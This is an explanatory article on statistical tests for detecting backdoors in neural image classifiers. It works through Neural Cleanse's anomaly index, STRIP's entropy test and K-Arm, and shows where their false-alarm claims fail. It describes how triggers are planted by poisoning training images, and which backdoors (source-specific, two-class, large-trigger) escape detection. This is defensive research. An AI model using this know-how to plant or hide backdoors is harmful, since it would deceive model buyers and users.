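# Statistical tests for detecting backdoors in neural image classifiers

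## What is a backdoor in an image classifier, and what can be tested?

An image classifier is a program that assigns each picture to one class from a fixed list, such as the ten digits or the different kinds of traffic sign. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that an attacker has put into a classifier. A backdoored classifier labels ordinary pictures correctly, but when a picture contains a particular pattern (the trigger), it gives a label that the attacker chose beforehand (the target class). Much of the literature calls a backdoor a trojan. A clean model has no backdoor, and a clean image has no trigger.

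Training a large network takes more computing power than most organisations own, so they pay someone else to do it or download a finished network. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) introduced the backdoor attack on image classifiers and pointed out that both practices leave the training to an outsider, who could insert a backdoor. Statistical tests try to determine whether this happened by using measurements on the finished classifier or on the images it receives.

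### From an image to a label

To a computer a picture is a grid of numbers. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, one for each pixel in each of three colours. The classifier is usually a neural network, which passes these numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function. A last step, the softmax function, turns the result into one number per class, none of them negative and all adding up to one. These are the class probabilities, and the label is the class with the highest. If a traffic-sign model gives 0.96 to "stop" and spreads the other 0.04 over the remaining classes, its label is "stop". (Nothing guarantees that a model is right 96% of the time when it outputs 0.96.)

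A training program sets the model's weights by running through thousands of labelled images, comparing the model's output with the correct label for each, and adjusting the weights to reduce the loss, a penalty for error. Nobody specifies what a stop sign looks like, so the weights end up encoding whatever regularities in the training images lowered the loss, including any that an attacker placed there.

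### Planting a backdoor

In *Neural Cleanse*, Wang, Yao and colleagues built a simple backdoor. They took 35,288 training images of German traffic signs in 43 classes and picked one class at random as the target. They stamped a white square, 4 by 4 pixels, in the bottom right corner of about a tenth of the images and changed the labels of those images to the target class. Then they trained an ordinary network on the altered data. The easiest way to lower the loss on the stamped images was to predict the target class whenever the square appeared, and the network learned this rule along with the legitimate ones.

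The attack success rate, the share of triggered images that the model assigns to the target class, was 97.40%. Accuracy on clean test images was 96.51%, compared with 96.83% for a network that Wang and colleagues trained in the same way on unaltered data. The backdoored network therefore misclassified about 40 more of the 12,630 test images. The same procedure on handwritten digits gave an attack success rate of 99.90% and a clean accuracy of 98.54%, compared with 98.88% for a network trained on unaltered data.

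An attacker can succeed by altering only a small share of the training images. In *STRIP*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2019) stamped a corner square on 600 of 50,000 digit images and reached an attack success rate of 99.86%. Their backdoored network was slightly more accurate on clean digits than its clean counterpart, at 98.86% against 98.62%. The trigger can also be a physical object. Gu and colleagues photographed a real stop sign with a yellow Post-it note stuck on it, and their backdoored network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

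In the literature, attackers most often insert a backdoor by altering the training data, which is called data poisoning. They can also edit the weights directly or build the backdoor into the network's architecture, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors.

### Why accuracy testing does not help

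A careful buyer will test a model on images held back from training and reject it if its accuracy is below some target. Gu and colleagues include this check in their account of the attack, so the attacker has to supply a model that passes it. The figures above suggest that this is easy. Accuracy is an average over the images the buyer happens to have. If none of them carries the trigger, the average doesn't measure how the model behaves on triggered images, and adding more clean images only gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on clean images.

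A small loss of accuracy is weak evidence of a backdoor. Gu and colleagues planted ninety different backdoors in a digit classifier, one for every ordered pair of digits. The error rate on clean images ranged from 0.17 percentage points above that of the clean network to 0.05 points below it. Training the same network twice with different random starting weights can also produce differences of that size in either direction. The buyer also rarely has a clean version of the network to compare with, since a buyer able to train one would have had less reason to buy.

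A defender is also unlikely to find the trigger by guessing. A 4 by 4 colour patch contains 48 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so there are more than 10^115 possible patches, even before choosing a position. This count somewhat overstates the difficulty, because a network does not learn the trigger exactly and also responds to patterns that resemble it. But as Gao and colleagues stress, a trigger can have any shape, size, colour and position, and the defender knows none of these.

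### Which images a trigger works on

The white square on the traffic signs is the trigger of an input-agnostic backdoor, which works on images of every class. An attacker can also build a source-specific backdoor, whose trigger works only on images from classes the attacker has selected. Wang and colleagues call this a "partial" backdoor. Gao and colleagues made one in a classifier for ten kinds of everyday object, with "horse" as the target class and seven source classes, including cats, dogs and aeroplanes. The classifier labelled images from the source classes as horses 98.20% of the time on average when they were stamped with the trigger. For the two remaining classes, it labelled 19.7% of stamped ship images and 12.4% of stamped truck images as horses.

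The restriction is imperfect, as those last two figures show, but it changes what a tester can expect. An input-agnostic trigger has to override the content of any image, which is convenient for the attacker but is also the property that the best-known statistical tests exploit. A source-specific trigger has much less of this property, so those tests have less to detect. Averaging the attack success rate over all classes would also make Gao and colleagues' backdoor look weaker than it is on the images the attacker cares about.

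### Backdoors and adversarial examples

A backdoor differs from an adversarial example, which is an image that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model mislabels it. An adversarial example exploits an error left by honest training and needs no tampering with the model, so Gu and colleagues compare such inputs to bugs in non-malicious models. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes the two attacks by what the attacker controls. Both require control of the image at the time of use, but backdoor poisoning also requires control of the training data.

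Wang and colleagues add that a trigger works on many images, whereas an adversarial change is made to fit one image and fails on others. This second difference is a fair rule of thumb, but there are exceptions. Vassilev and colleagues describe universal perturbations, which are single small changes that make an untampered network mislabel most of the images they are added to. Reese and colleagues report similar "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learns by itself from its training data, such as associating grassy backgrounds with cows. An attacker may be able to exploit these shortcuts much like a planted trigger.

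Only the model's history cleanly separates a backdoor from a similar weakness that nobody planted, and a test on a finished model measures its behaviour. If a tester finds a small pattern that sends almost any image to one class, the model has a weakness, whatever the cause. Concluding that somebody planted it requires a further inference.

### Testing a model and testing an image

Before putting a model to use, a tester might want to know whether it contains a backdoor. Once the model is in service, the tester might want to know whether each incoming image carries a trigger. Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, call these model backdoor detection and sample backdoor detection; "model-level" and "image-level" testing are shorter names. Neural Cleanse is a model-level test that searches each class for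 an unusually small trigger. STRIP is an image-level test that blends an incoming image with others and measures how much the model's output varies.

A model-level test produces one decision, and an alarm may mean discarding or repairing an expensive model. An image-level test produces a decision for every image, so if it wrongly flags 1% of 100,000 clean images a day, someone has to deal with 1,000 false alarms.

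In both cases the tester usually has the model and a modest set of clean, correctly labelled images. *SoK* (Abad, Krček and colleagues, 2025), a review of 183 papers on backdoor defences, describes a trusted clean set as a standard assumption in the field. The tester does not have triggered images or the poisoned training data, which an attacker is unlikely to supply with the model. Reese and colleagues say their programme concentrated on finished models because organisations that acquire models from vendors or public repositories often have little or no view of the training. Even a customer who supplied the training images is not much better off, since the trainer can secretly add stamped copies.

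Tests differ in how much access to the model they require. Neural Cleanse computes how the output responds to small changes in the input, which in practice requires the weights. STRIP needs only the class probabilities, so testers can run it on a model they access through someone else's service.

### The vocabulary of a statistical test

A tester can use hypothesis testing. The null hypothesis, which the tester keeps unless the evidence goes against it, is that the model is clean in model-level testing, or that the image is clean in image-level testing. The tester computes a test statistic, a number that should differ when a backdoor or trigger is present. The statistic also varies among clean models or images, and its distribution across them is called the null distribution. The tester raises an alarm when the statistic passes a threshold.

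The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of getting a statistic at least as suspicious as the one observed. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

A backdoor test has two error rates. The false-alarm rate is the share of clean models, or clean images, that it flags. The miss rate is the share of backdoored models, or triggered images, that it fails to flag, and power is one minus the miss rate. You need both rates to judge a test, because a test that never flags anything has a false-alarm rate of zero but a miss rate of one.

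Gao and colleagues' experiment on digits, with a corner square as the trigger, shows how lowering one of the two rates raises the other. Their statistic is prediction entropy, the uncertainty in the model's output, measured in bits and averaged over blended copies of one image. Its mean was 0.196 bits for clean images and much lower for triggered ones, so the test flags an image when its entropy is at or below the threshold.

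| Threshold (bits) | False-alarm rate | Miss rate | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.058 | 3% | 0.75% | 99.25% |
| 0.046 | 2% | 1.10% | 98.90% |
| 0.026 | 1% | 1.85% | 98.15% |

An image with an entropy of 0.03 bits has a p-value between 1% and 2%, so it sets off the alarm at the first two thresholds but not at the third. Gao and colleagues tested 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered digits. Moving from the loosest threshold to the strictest should reduce false alarms on the clean images by about 40, but it increases the number of triggered images missed from 15 to 37.

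Gao and colleagues chose the false-alarm rates in advance and measured the miss rates. They fitted a bell curve to the entropies of clean images and set thresholds at the points below which 3%, 2% and 1% of the curve lies. Any tester with clean images can do this, although the curve may not fit well. To measure the miss rates, they used triggered images, which they had because they planted the backdoor themselves. A real tester does not have these images, and a miss rate measured on one trigger in one network may not hold for another.

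For model-level tests, even the false-alarm rate is hard to estimate. A tester may have thousands of clean images but typically has only one model, and estimating how often a test flags clean models requires either a collection of models known to be clean or an assumption about how the statistic varies among them. Pichler and colleagues observe that almost all papers proposing defences evaluate them only on backdoored models and report no false-alarm rate for clean ones. A test that flagged every model would score perfectly in such an evaluation. Abad and colleagues similarly found in their review that most papers do not discuss what the defence does to a clean model, though the number that do has grown over the years.

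## How is the anomaly index computed?

The anomaly index comes from Neural Cleanse and is a single number for a whole model. For each class, the test searches for a reversed trigger, the smallest pattern that makes the model assign images of the other classes to that class. The index measures how far the smallest reversed trigger falls below the typical size for that model. The test doesn't need a second model because it compares the model's classes with one another.

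### Why a backdoor makes one class easy to reach

A single fixed pattern that makes a traffic-sign model read all other signs as "stop" has to override whatever the model uses to recognise each of those signs. Such patterns usually exist for a clean model, but they tend to cover a fair amount of the image.

A backdoor changes this for the target class. If a white square of 4 by 4 pixels sends any image there, nobody needs to alter more than 16 pixels. Wang and colleagues write this as an inequality. Let δ(t) be the smallest change that moves images of all other classes into class t, and let |T| be the size of the trigger. Then

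δ(t) ≤ |T|

The trigger is one of the patterns that make the model classify images as t, so the smallest such pattern can't be larger than the trigger. The other classes have no such limit. An attacker who wants to avoid notice will also keep the trigger small, so Wang and colleagues expect δ(t) to be far below the value for any other class.

The inequality holds almost by definition, at least for an input-agnostic backdoor. The expectation that δ(t) will stand out is an empirical assumption about attackers and models, and it can fail when the trigger is large.

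### Searching for the smallest trigger

The search needs a way to describe any candidate trigger with numbers that an optimiser can adjust. Neural Cleanse uses a pattern Δ, which holds a colour for every pixel, and a mask m, which holds a number between 0 and 1 for every pixel. Stamping the trigger on an image x gives a new image x′:

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

The formula applies to each pixel separately, with the same mask value m for all three colours. A value of 0 keeps the original pixel, 1 replaces it with the pattern, and 0.5 mixes the two equally. The mask for the attacker's white square has sixteen ones in the corner and zeros everywhere else. Attackers had mostly used such all-or-nothing masks, but Wang and colleagues allow intermediate values so that an optimiser can change the mask gradually and measure whether each small change helps.

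This description covers stickers, patches and faint overlays that sit in the same place on every image, but not triggers that bend the image or change with its content. *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization* (2025) lists advance knowledge of the trigger's mechanism as an assumption of early detectors that reconstruct triggers.

The size of a trigger is the L1 norm of its mask, written |m|, which is the sum of all the mask values. A fully replaced pixel adds 1 and a half-replaced pixel adds 0.5, so the white square has a norm of 16. Colour doesn't affect the norm, so replacing a grey pixel with a slightly lighter grey adds as much as replacing it with bright red.

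For a given class t, the optimiser looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

cross-entropy(t, f(x′)) + λ · |m|

averaged over the clean images. Here f(x′) stands for the model's class probabilities for the stamped image. The cross-entropy is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model gives to class t. It is 0.69 when that probability is 0.5 and falls to 0.01 when it is 0.99, so minimising it pushes stamped images towards class t. The second term penalises large masks, and the weight λ sets the exchange rate between the two. The procedure resembles training turned around: the model's weights stay fixed and the optimiser adjusts the input.

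If λ is too small, the search returns a larger trigger than necessary, and if it is too large, the loss is lowest for an almost empty mask that flips nothing. The right value also differs between classes, so Neural Cleanse adjusts λ during the search to find a trigger that flips more than 99% of the images.

The program that runs the search, *visualizer.py* (Wang, 2018), starts λ at zero, so that at first only misclassification counts. Once at least 99% of the images have flipped for ten rounds in a row, λ takes a preset positive value. The program then multiplies λ by 1.5 after ten consecutive rounds at or above 99%, and divides it by about 1.84 after ten consecutive rounds below. The mask therefore shrinks until the trigger begins to fail, grows back, and shrinks again. The program keeps the smallest mask that has reached 99%. It stops when λ has both risen and fallen and the best norm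 has not fallen by more than 1% in twenty rounds, or when it reaches its limit on rounds.

The program then repeats the search for every class, which gives 43 reversed triggers for a model that recognizes 43 kinds of traffic sign. Each search has the same target success rate, so the triggers' sizes are comparable, and a working reversed trigger is not evidence of a backdoor. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applied Neural Cleanse to versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. The reversed triggers succeeded on 99.64% of images for the clean model and on 99.34% to 99.52% for models with four kinds of backdoor. Their average norm, which measures size, was 9,875 for the clean model and between 575 and 4,896 for the backdoored ones.

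The optimiser isn't guaranteed to find the smallest possible mask, so each norm is an estimate that may be too high. Wang's program also saves the last mask even if the search never reaches 99%, so a tester should check that every reversed trigger works before comparing norms.

The search doesn't need the training data. Wang and colleagues used that data in their main experiments, but when they repeated the test with half of the held-out test images instead, it separated backdoored models from clean ones just as before.

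### From a list of sizes to one number

The remaining step is to decide whether the smallest norm is unusually small. Suppose a classifier of 32 by 32 images has ten classes, whose reversed triggers have norms of 12, 40, 48, 55, 58, 62, 66, 73, 80 and 96.

The median is halfway between the fifth and sixth values, so it is 60. The distances from 60 are 48, 20, 12, 5, 2, 2, 6, 13, 20 and 36. Sorting these and taking their median gives 12.5, which is the median absolute deviation, or MAD. The anomaly index of the model is

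(median of the norms − smallest norm) / (1.4826 × MAD)

which here is (60 − 12) / (1.4826 × 12.5), or about 2.6. The alarm threshold is 2, so the test flags this model.

The anomaly index uses the median and the MAD because extreme values distort the more familiar mean and standard deviation. If one search went badly and returned 960 instead of 96, the standard deviation of the ten norms would jump from 23 to 287, while the median and the MAD would not change. A very small norm also inflates the standard deviation, which makes that norm harder to detect. In a set of ten values, no value can lie more than 2.85 sample standard deviations from the mean, whereas the anomaly index has no upper limit.

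The constant 1.4826 scales the MAD to match the standard deviation of normally distributed data. In a normal distribution (the bell curve), half of all values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre. The MAD is the distance from the median within which half of the values lie, so for normal data it equals 0.6745 standard deviations. Multiplying it by 1 / 0.6745, or 1.4826, therefore gives the standard deviation. SAS's *Why are some dispersion statistics re-scaled?* (2026), a tutorial by statistician Rick Wicklin, checks this by simulation. In 10,000 samples of 100 values from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the MAD averaged 0.6707, which implies a constant of 1.4910, close to the theoretical value.

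An index of 2 places the smallest norm two estimated standard deviations below the median, or 2.97 unscaled MADs. Multiplying the MAD by 1.4826 only changes its units and doesn't make the norms normally distributed.

A tester can calculate the same ratio for every class. Wang and colleagues flag each class whose norm is below the median and whose index is above 2, which they take to mean a probability above 95% that the class is an outlier. They ignore unusually large norms because a class that is hard to reach is not suspicious. The model's index is the index of its smallest norm, and the flagged class is the suspected target.

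### A traffic-sign example

Wang and colleagues released their code with a backdoored traffic-sign model and the output of the test on it. The median of the 43 norms was 64.47, and the smallest was 16.12, for class 33. The output gives 13.24 as the MAD, but this figure already includes the factor of 1.4826. (The raw MAD is about 8.93.) The anomaly index is therefore

(64.47 − 16.12) / 13.24 = 3.65

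which is well above 2. A class in this model would need a norm below 64.47 − 2 × 13.24, or about 38, to set off the alarm, and class 33 was the only one that did. Anyone who overlooks the rescaling and multiplies by 1.4826 again will get 2.46. That is still an alarm here, but the same slip would hide a backdoor with a correct index of 2.5.

The typical class required a pattern equivalent to fully replacing 64 of the image's 1,024 pixels, or about 6%, compared with about 1.6% for class 33.

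If this sample model carries the 4 by 4 square that Wang and colleagues describe in their paper, the norm of 16.12 is slightly above the supposed cap of 16, probably for two reasons. The optimiser only approximates the minimum, and it has to flip 99% of the images, which the square in the paper did not achieve. The cap applies only to the success rate that the trigger achieves, so a search with a higher required rate can end with a slightly larger pattern.

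### The original experiment

In 2019 Wang and colleagues reported results for six backdoored models and their clean counterparts. They made four of the backdoored models themselves, using white squares that covered between 1% and 2% of the image as triggers. These four models recognised handwritten digits, traffic signs, 1,283 people in YouTube videos, and 65 public figures from the PubFig collection.

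The other two models recognised 2,622 faces and came from the researchers who devised the Trojan Attack. The attack does not require the original training data. The attacker chooses neurons (units inside the network), designs a trigger that activates them strongly, and retrains the network to connect that activity with the target class. One model's trigger was a square, and the other's was a watermark of text and a symbol. Each trigger covered about 7% of the image.

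All six backdoored models had an anomaly index above 3, and all their clean counterparts were below 2. In every backdoored model, the target class had the smallest norm. However, the sample was very small. The two Trojan Attack models are altered copies of one face-recognition network, so the six pairs contain only five distinct clean models. A test that wrongly flags 45% of clean models would still flag none of five about one time in twenty.

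The test was less precise at identifying the target class. It flagged 23 clean classes along with the real target in the YouTube faces model, and one clean class in the Trojan Attack model with the square. Wang and colleagues say these classes are more vulnerable than the rest, and suggest that a user would want to know about them. That may be so, but no class had an anomaly index above 2 in the clean network for the same YouTube faces, and their explanation doesn't account for why 23 clean classes exceeded that threshold once the network had a backdoor.

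Wang and colleagues also compared each reversed trigger with the attacker's own:

| Model | Norm of original trigger | Norm of reversed trigger | Reversed as share of original | Neuron overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 16 | 12.00 | 75% | 0.81 |
| Traffic signs | 16 | 14.71 | 92% | 0.89 |
| YouTube faces | 25 | 22.79 | 91% | 0.58 |
| PubFig faces | 576 | 171.11 | 30% | 0.78 |
| Trojan Attack, square | 3,481 | 311.24 | 9% | 0.10 |
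| Trojan Attack, watermark | 3,598 | 574.24 | 16% | 0.12 |

The overlap between two triggers is calculated from the 1% of neurons in the second-to-last layer that matter most for each trigger. It is the number of neurons common to both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. A value of 1 means that the two sets are the same.

In the first four models, the reversed trigger appeared in the same corner as the white square and looked roughly like it, but some pixels were missing and, in the colour images, some weren't white. Wang and colleagues say this is partly because a network does not learn the exact shape and colour of its trigger, so a slightly different pattern can work better than the attacker's. They add that the size penalty removes pixels that aren't needed to activate the backdoor.

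In the two Trojan Attack models, by contrast, the reversed triggers appeared elsewhere in the image and looked nothing like the originals. They were also smaller, by a factor of about eleven in one model and six in the other. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the attack's retraining of the network around a few chosen neurons, which also disturbs others. This leaves the model vulnerable to many patterns besides the intended one, and the search finds the smallest of them.

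A mismatch between the reversed trigger and the attacker's original doesn't harm the anomaly index, and may even help, since the index depends only on how small the reversed trigger is. The mismatch does matter to anyone who assumes the reversed trigger shows what the attacker planted. When Wang and colleagues tried to repair the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger, they disabled the 30% of neurons that responded most to the reversed trigger. The reversed trigger's success rate fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's original trigger still worked 87.3% of the time.

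### The cost of testing every class

Running one search per class is manageable for ten digits but slow for a large model. For the 1,283 classes of YouTube faces, Wang and colleagues needed an average of 14.6 seconds per class on one Nvidia Titan X graphics card, or 5.2 hours for all of them. They put the full analysis of the larger Trojan Attack networks at up to 17 days. Other factors besides the number of classes also affect the running time. *Isolate Trigger* (2025) reports that Neural Cleanse takes 2.32 seconds per sample on digits and 74.84 seconds on traffic signs, a 32-fold increase for 4.3 times as many classes.

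Wang and colleagues observed that the search finds a rough solution early and that most of the running time goes to refining it, so they proposed a shortcut. They ran all the searches together for a few rounds and after each round listed the 100 classes with the smallest norms. They stopped once consecutive lists had shared more than 50 classes for ten rounds. They then completed the search for the 100 classes on the list, and for another 100 chosen at random to estimate the spread of ordinary norms.

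On the YouTube faces, the shortcut took 1.3 hours, 75% less time than the full search. It identified the target class with an index of 3.92, compared with 3.91 for the full search, and wrongly flagged 9 classes rather than 23. The scores for the two Trojan Attack models and their clean counterpart were also computed with the shortcut.

The shortcut can discard the target class if that class's trigger is not among the smallest early on. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a backdoored 14-class model from the US research programme TrojAI. A version of the shortcut kept the five classes with the smallest triggers after ten steps, and the target was not one of them. The paper also tracks 100 backdoored models from each of TrojAI's first four rounds, using its own search method. After a brief warm-up, the target class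 had the smallest trigger in only 60% to 70% of the models. With more optimisation, the share rose to about 90%.

Shen and colleagues measured an average accuracy of 58% for the shortcut on the TrojAI models, about half of which had a backdoor, and blamed the early selection. Their own figures suggest that early selection was only a small part of the problem, because the full search did almost as badly on these models. In the first round, the full search was right for 72% of models and the shortcut for 71%. In the three later rounds, the full search averaged 57% and the shortcut 55%.

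Shen and colleagues measured about 61 hours for the full search and 12 hours for the shortcut on a 1,000-class model trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Looking for source-specific backdoors takes far more computation because the tester has to run a separate search for each pair of source and target classes, and a model with 1,000 classes has 999,000 such pairs.

An alternative, K-Arm, divides computing time among the classes as it runs. In each round it usually works on the class whose trigger is small or shrinking fastest, but 30% of the time it picks a class at random, so that it still works on classes whose triggers shrink slowly at first. A preliminary check on clean images discards classes to which the model rarely gives a high score. With this check, K-Arm took 224 seconds per ImageNet model and correctly classified all 14 models in a trial with input-agnostic backdoors.

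K-Arm compares the smallest norm with a fixed limit instead of calculating an anomaly index. It leaves most of the searches unfinished, so there is no full set of norms from which to take a median and a MAD. The limit is 300 for the TrojAI models and 350 for ImageNet. Shen and colleagues examined the choice of limit using 20 clean and 20 backdoored TrojAI models. A tester with a single model of unknown history doesn't have such a set.

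## What does an anomaly index above 2 mean?

Wang and colleagues treat a class with an anomaly index above 2 as more than 95% likely to be an outlier. They also make a stronger claim, about the whole model. Their six backdoored models scored above 3, and they take this to mean a probability above 99.7% that a model is infected. Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022) also make this stronger kind of claim in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*, where they write that any model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to have a backdoor.

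About 95.4% of normally distributed values lie within two standard deviations of the centre, and 99.7% lie within three. Reading these percentages as the probability that a classifier is infected involves two mistakes. The first is treating the rarity of a low norm among clean classes as the probability of a backdoor. The second is applying a threshold meant for a single value to the smallest of many.

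### Rarity is not the probability of a backdoor

If the norms in a clean model follow a normal distribution, about 2.28% of them lie more than two standard deviations below the centre. The 95% figure counts both tails, but only the lower one matters here. The 2.28% is the probability of a low norm given that the class is clean. The claim about infection concerns the probability of a backdoor given a low norm, which can't be calculated from the normal distribution alone.

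If a tester examines 1,000 clean models, some will score above 2, and every one of those alarms will be false. The same is true of any alarms at a higher threshold. The probability that a flagged model has a backdoor depends on how common backdoors are among models of that kind, and on how often clean and backdoored models exceed the threshold.

In *How to Detect and Handle Outliers*, a guide for quality-control engineers, Iglewicz and Hoaglin (1993) use "outlier" for a value that appears inconsistent with the rest of the data, whether or not a different process produced it. In one of their examples, a wrongly set instrument corrupts four of twenty measurements. One of the four, 17.64, is far from everything else, but the other three fall among the good values, which run from about 7.4 to 7.9. Similarly, a backdoor's target class can have a norm that doesn't stand out. Iglewicz and Hoaglin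 also point out that random samples routinely contain suspicious-looking values with nothing wrong with them, so a class can have an outlying norm without a backdoor.

### The smallest of many norms

The figure of 2.28% applies to a class that the tester picks before seeing any norms. A model's index is that of its smallest norm, which has had many chances to be low. If the norms of a clean model with K classes are independent and normal, and the tester knows their true centre and spread, the probability that at least one class scores above the threshold of 2 is

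1 − (1 − 0.0228)^K

The table gives the results for the class counts in Wang and colleagues' experiments, along with the same calculation for two stricter thresholds.

| Classes | Expected number of classes above 2 | Chance of an alarm at 2 | Chance of an alarm at 3 | Chance of an alarm at 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.23 | 21% | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| 43 | 0.98 | 63% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| 65 | 1.5 | 78% | 8.4% | 1.5% |
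| 1,283 | 29 | nearly 100% | 82% | 26% |
| 2,622 | 60 | nearly 100% | 97% | 46% |

Under these assumptions, a threshold of 2 flags a fifth of clean digit classifiers and most clean traffic-sign classifiers. Iglewicz and Hoaglin make the same point with a value three standard deviations above the mean. A single normal draw is that high with probability 0.00135, but the probability that the largest draw is that high rises to 0.053 with 40 draws and 0.126 with 100.

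The backdoored YouTube faces model had an index of 3.91. A single normal value falls that far below the median about once in 22,000 draws, but the smallest of 1,283 normal values, one per class, does so about 6% of the time. A p-value of 6% does not meet the usual 5% standard or justify a probability of infection above 99.7%. A tester can avoid this problem by correcting the p-value for the number of classes.

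### What clean models score in practice

For models with a few dozen classes, the calculated false-alarm rate is fairly close to the observed one. *Stealthy Backdoors as Compression Artifacts* (2021) reports that Neural Cleanse flagged 6 of 10 clean traffic-sign models at the threshold of 2. Qiu and colleagues tested four larger clean networks on the same 43 classes, and two scored above 2. Wang and colleagues' own clean traffic-sign model passed. In total, 8 of the 15 models raised false alarms, or 53%, compared with a predicted 63%.

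There is also some evidence for ten classes. Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2020), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, trained 25 clean networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They ran four versions of Neural Cleanse on each network, always with a threshold of 2:

| Version of the search | False alarms among 25 clean models |
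|---|---|
| Size penalty of 1.5, trigger must flip 80% of images | 16% |
| Size penalty of 1.0, trigger must flip 80% of images | 24% |
| Size penalty of 1.5, L2 norm instead of L1 | 28% |
| Size penalty of 1.5, trigger must flip 50% of images | 4% |

Three of the four rates are near the predicted 21%. With 25 models, each alarm changes the rate by four percentage points, so the agreement is rough. The rates range from 4% to 28% on the same networks, so the false-alarm rate depends on search settings unrelated to the threshold.

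The calculation fails badly for the large clean face models. If the norms of Wang and colleagues' clean YouTube faces model were independent and normal, about 29 of its 1,283 classes should have had an index above 2, and the chance of having none would be less than one in a trillion. None did, and neither did any class in the clean network with 2,622 faces. The backdoored version of the YouTube model, by contrast, had 23 falsely flagged classes, fairly close to the expected 29.

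The normal calculation gives roughly the right count for the backdoored network but is far off for the clean one, which has the same design and was trained on the same faces. The agreement in the backdoored network is poor evidence that its norms were normally distributed, because many differently shaped distributions have about 2% of their values in that region. Dependence between the classes could make alarms cluster in some models, but the expected count would still be 29, so the clean network would have to be an extreme case for dependence to explain its count. A simpler explanation is that clean networks' norms have a shorter lower tail than the bell curve, at least for these faces, and that planting the backdoor lengthened the tail for some classes besides the target.

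If that is right, the threshold of 2 has no fixed false-alarm rate. The rate depends on the number of classes and on the distribution of the norms, which varies with the task and the network.

### Skewed norms

Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the norms are distributed asymmetrically and can't be negative, but add that later work has shown the MAD to work for asymmetric data too. The MAD does measure spread in such data, but converting an index of 2 into a percentage still requires assuming a normal distribution.

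Skew matters because the MAD combines distances above the median with distances below it. If the large norms are more spread out than the small ones, they increase the MAD, and the index then understates how unusual a small norm is.

Suppose the logarithms of the norms follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.3 (a lognormal distribution). About two thirds of the norms then lie between 74% and 135% of the median, which is a mild skew. The MAD is 20% of the median, and a class needs a norm below 41% of the median to reach an index of 2. About one class in 740 falls that low, compared with one in 44 if the norms were normally distributed. A clean model with 1,283 classes would have fewer than two such classes on average, and about 18% of these models would have none. If the standard deviation of the logarithms is 0.5 instead, a class needs a norm below 3% of the median, and false alarms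 practically disappear. An ordinary skew in the norms would therefore be enough to explain why the clean face model passed.

The test can't flag a backdoor in some models. Since no norm is below zero, a model's index can't exceed its median norm divided by its rescaled MAD. If the MAD is more than 34% of the median, even a class with a norm of zero would score below 2. A tester should check this limit before treating a low index as reassuring. In Wang and colleagues' sample traffic-sign model, the limit was 64.47 / 13.24, or about 4.9, well above the threshold of 2.

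NIST's *Detection of Outliers*, a page in its handbook of statistical methods, warns that an apparent outlier may only show that the data are not normally distributed. It recommends drawing a normal probability plot before testing for outliers. This plots the sorted values against those expected from a normal distribution, so normal data fall on a straight line. If the data are lognormal, the page recommends taking logarithms before testing.

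This choice can change the index a great deal. The ten-class example in the previous section has an index of 2.6 when calculated from the raw norms and 5.2 when calculated from their logarithms. Taking logarithms makes the test more sensitive to small norms, but if the norms are lognormal, it also raises the false-alarm rate back to the level in the table for normal norms. Neural Cleanse uses the raw norms. A tester with 1,283 norms could plot them to check whether that is sensible, but ten norms are too few to show much about the lower tail.

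### Two classes and three classes

For a model with two classes, such as one that sorts scans into "tumour" and "no tumour", the index fails completely. Qiu and colleagues prove this in a few lines. Call the two norms a and b, with a smaller than b. The median is (a + b) / 2. Both norms lie at the same distance from it, (b − a) / 2, so the MAD is also (b − a) / 2. The index is therefore

[(b − a) / 2] / [1.4826 × (b − a) / 2] = 1 / 1.4826 = 0.67

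When a classifier has only two classes, the norms cancel out of the anomaly index. A model with norms of 3 and 900 gets the same index as one with norms of 59 and 60, and both pass. No threshold can separate backdoored models from clean ones, because every pair of unequal norms gives the same index. If the two norms are equal, the index is zero divided by zero. *Post-Training Detection of Backdoor Attacks for Two-Class and Multi-Attack Scenarios* (2022) avoids this problem by assessing each class with a statistic that doesn't depend on the other classes' scores.

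With three classes the index varies, but not in a useful way. Let the sorted norms be a, b and c. The median is b, so the distances from it are b − a, zero and c − b. The median of these three distances is the smaller of the two gaps, and the index is

(b − a) / (1.4826 × the smaller of b − a and c − b)

If the lower gap is no larger than the upper gap, the index is again 0.67. Otherwise, the index is 0.67 times the ratio of the lower gap to the upper gap, so it exceeds 2 only when the lower gap is at least 2.97 times the upper gap.

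The index does not depend on the absolute size of the norms, so it can be misleading. A model with norms of 58, 60 and 60.5 has an index of 2.7, although all three classes are about equally hard to reach. A model with norms of 5, 60 and 100 has an index of 0.93 and passes, although a five-pixel pattern is enough to make it assign any image to one of its classes.

False alarms are common too. For three independent normal values, the probability that the lower gap exceeds r times the upper gap is

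1 − arctan(r√3 / (r + 2)) / 60°

At r = 2.97 this comes to 23%. The formula for K classes, which assumes the tester knows the true spread, gives 7% for K = 3. The figures differ because the tester has to estimate the spread from the same three norms.

### Ten classes

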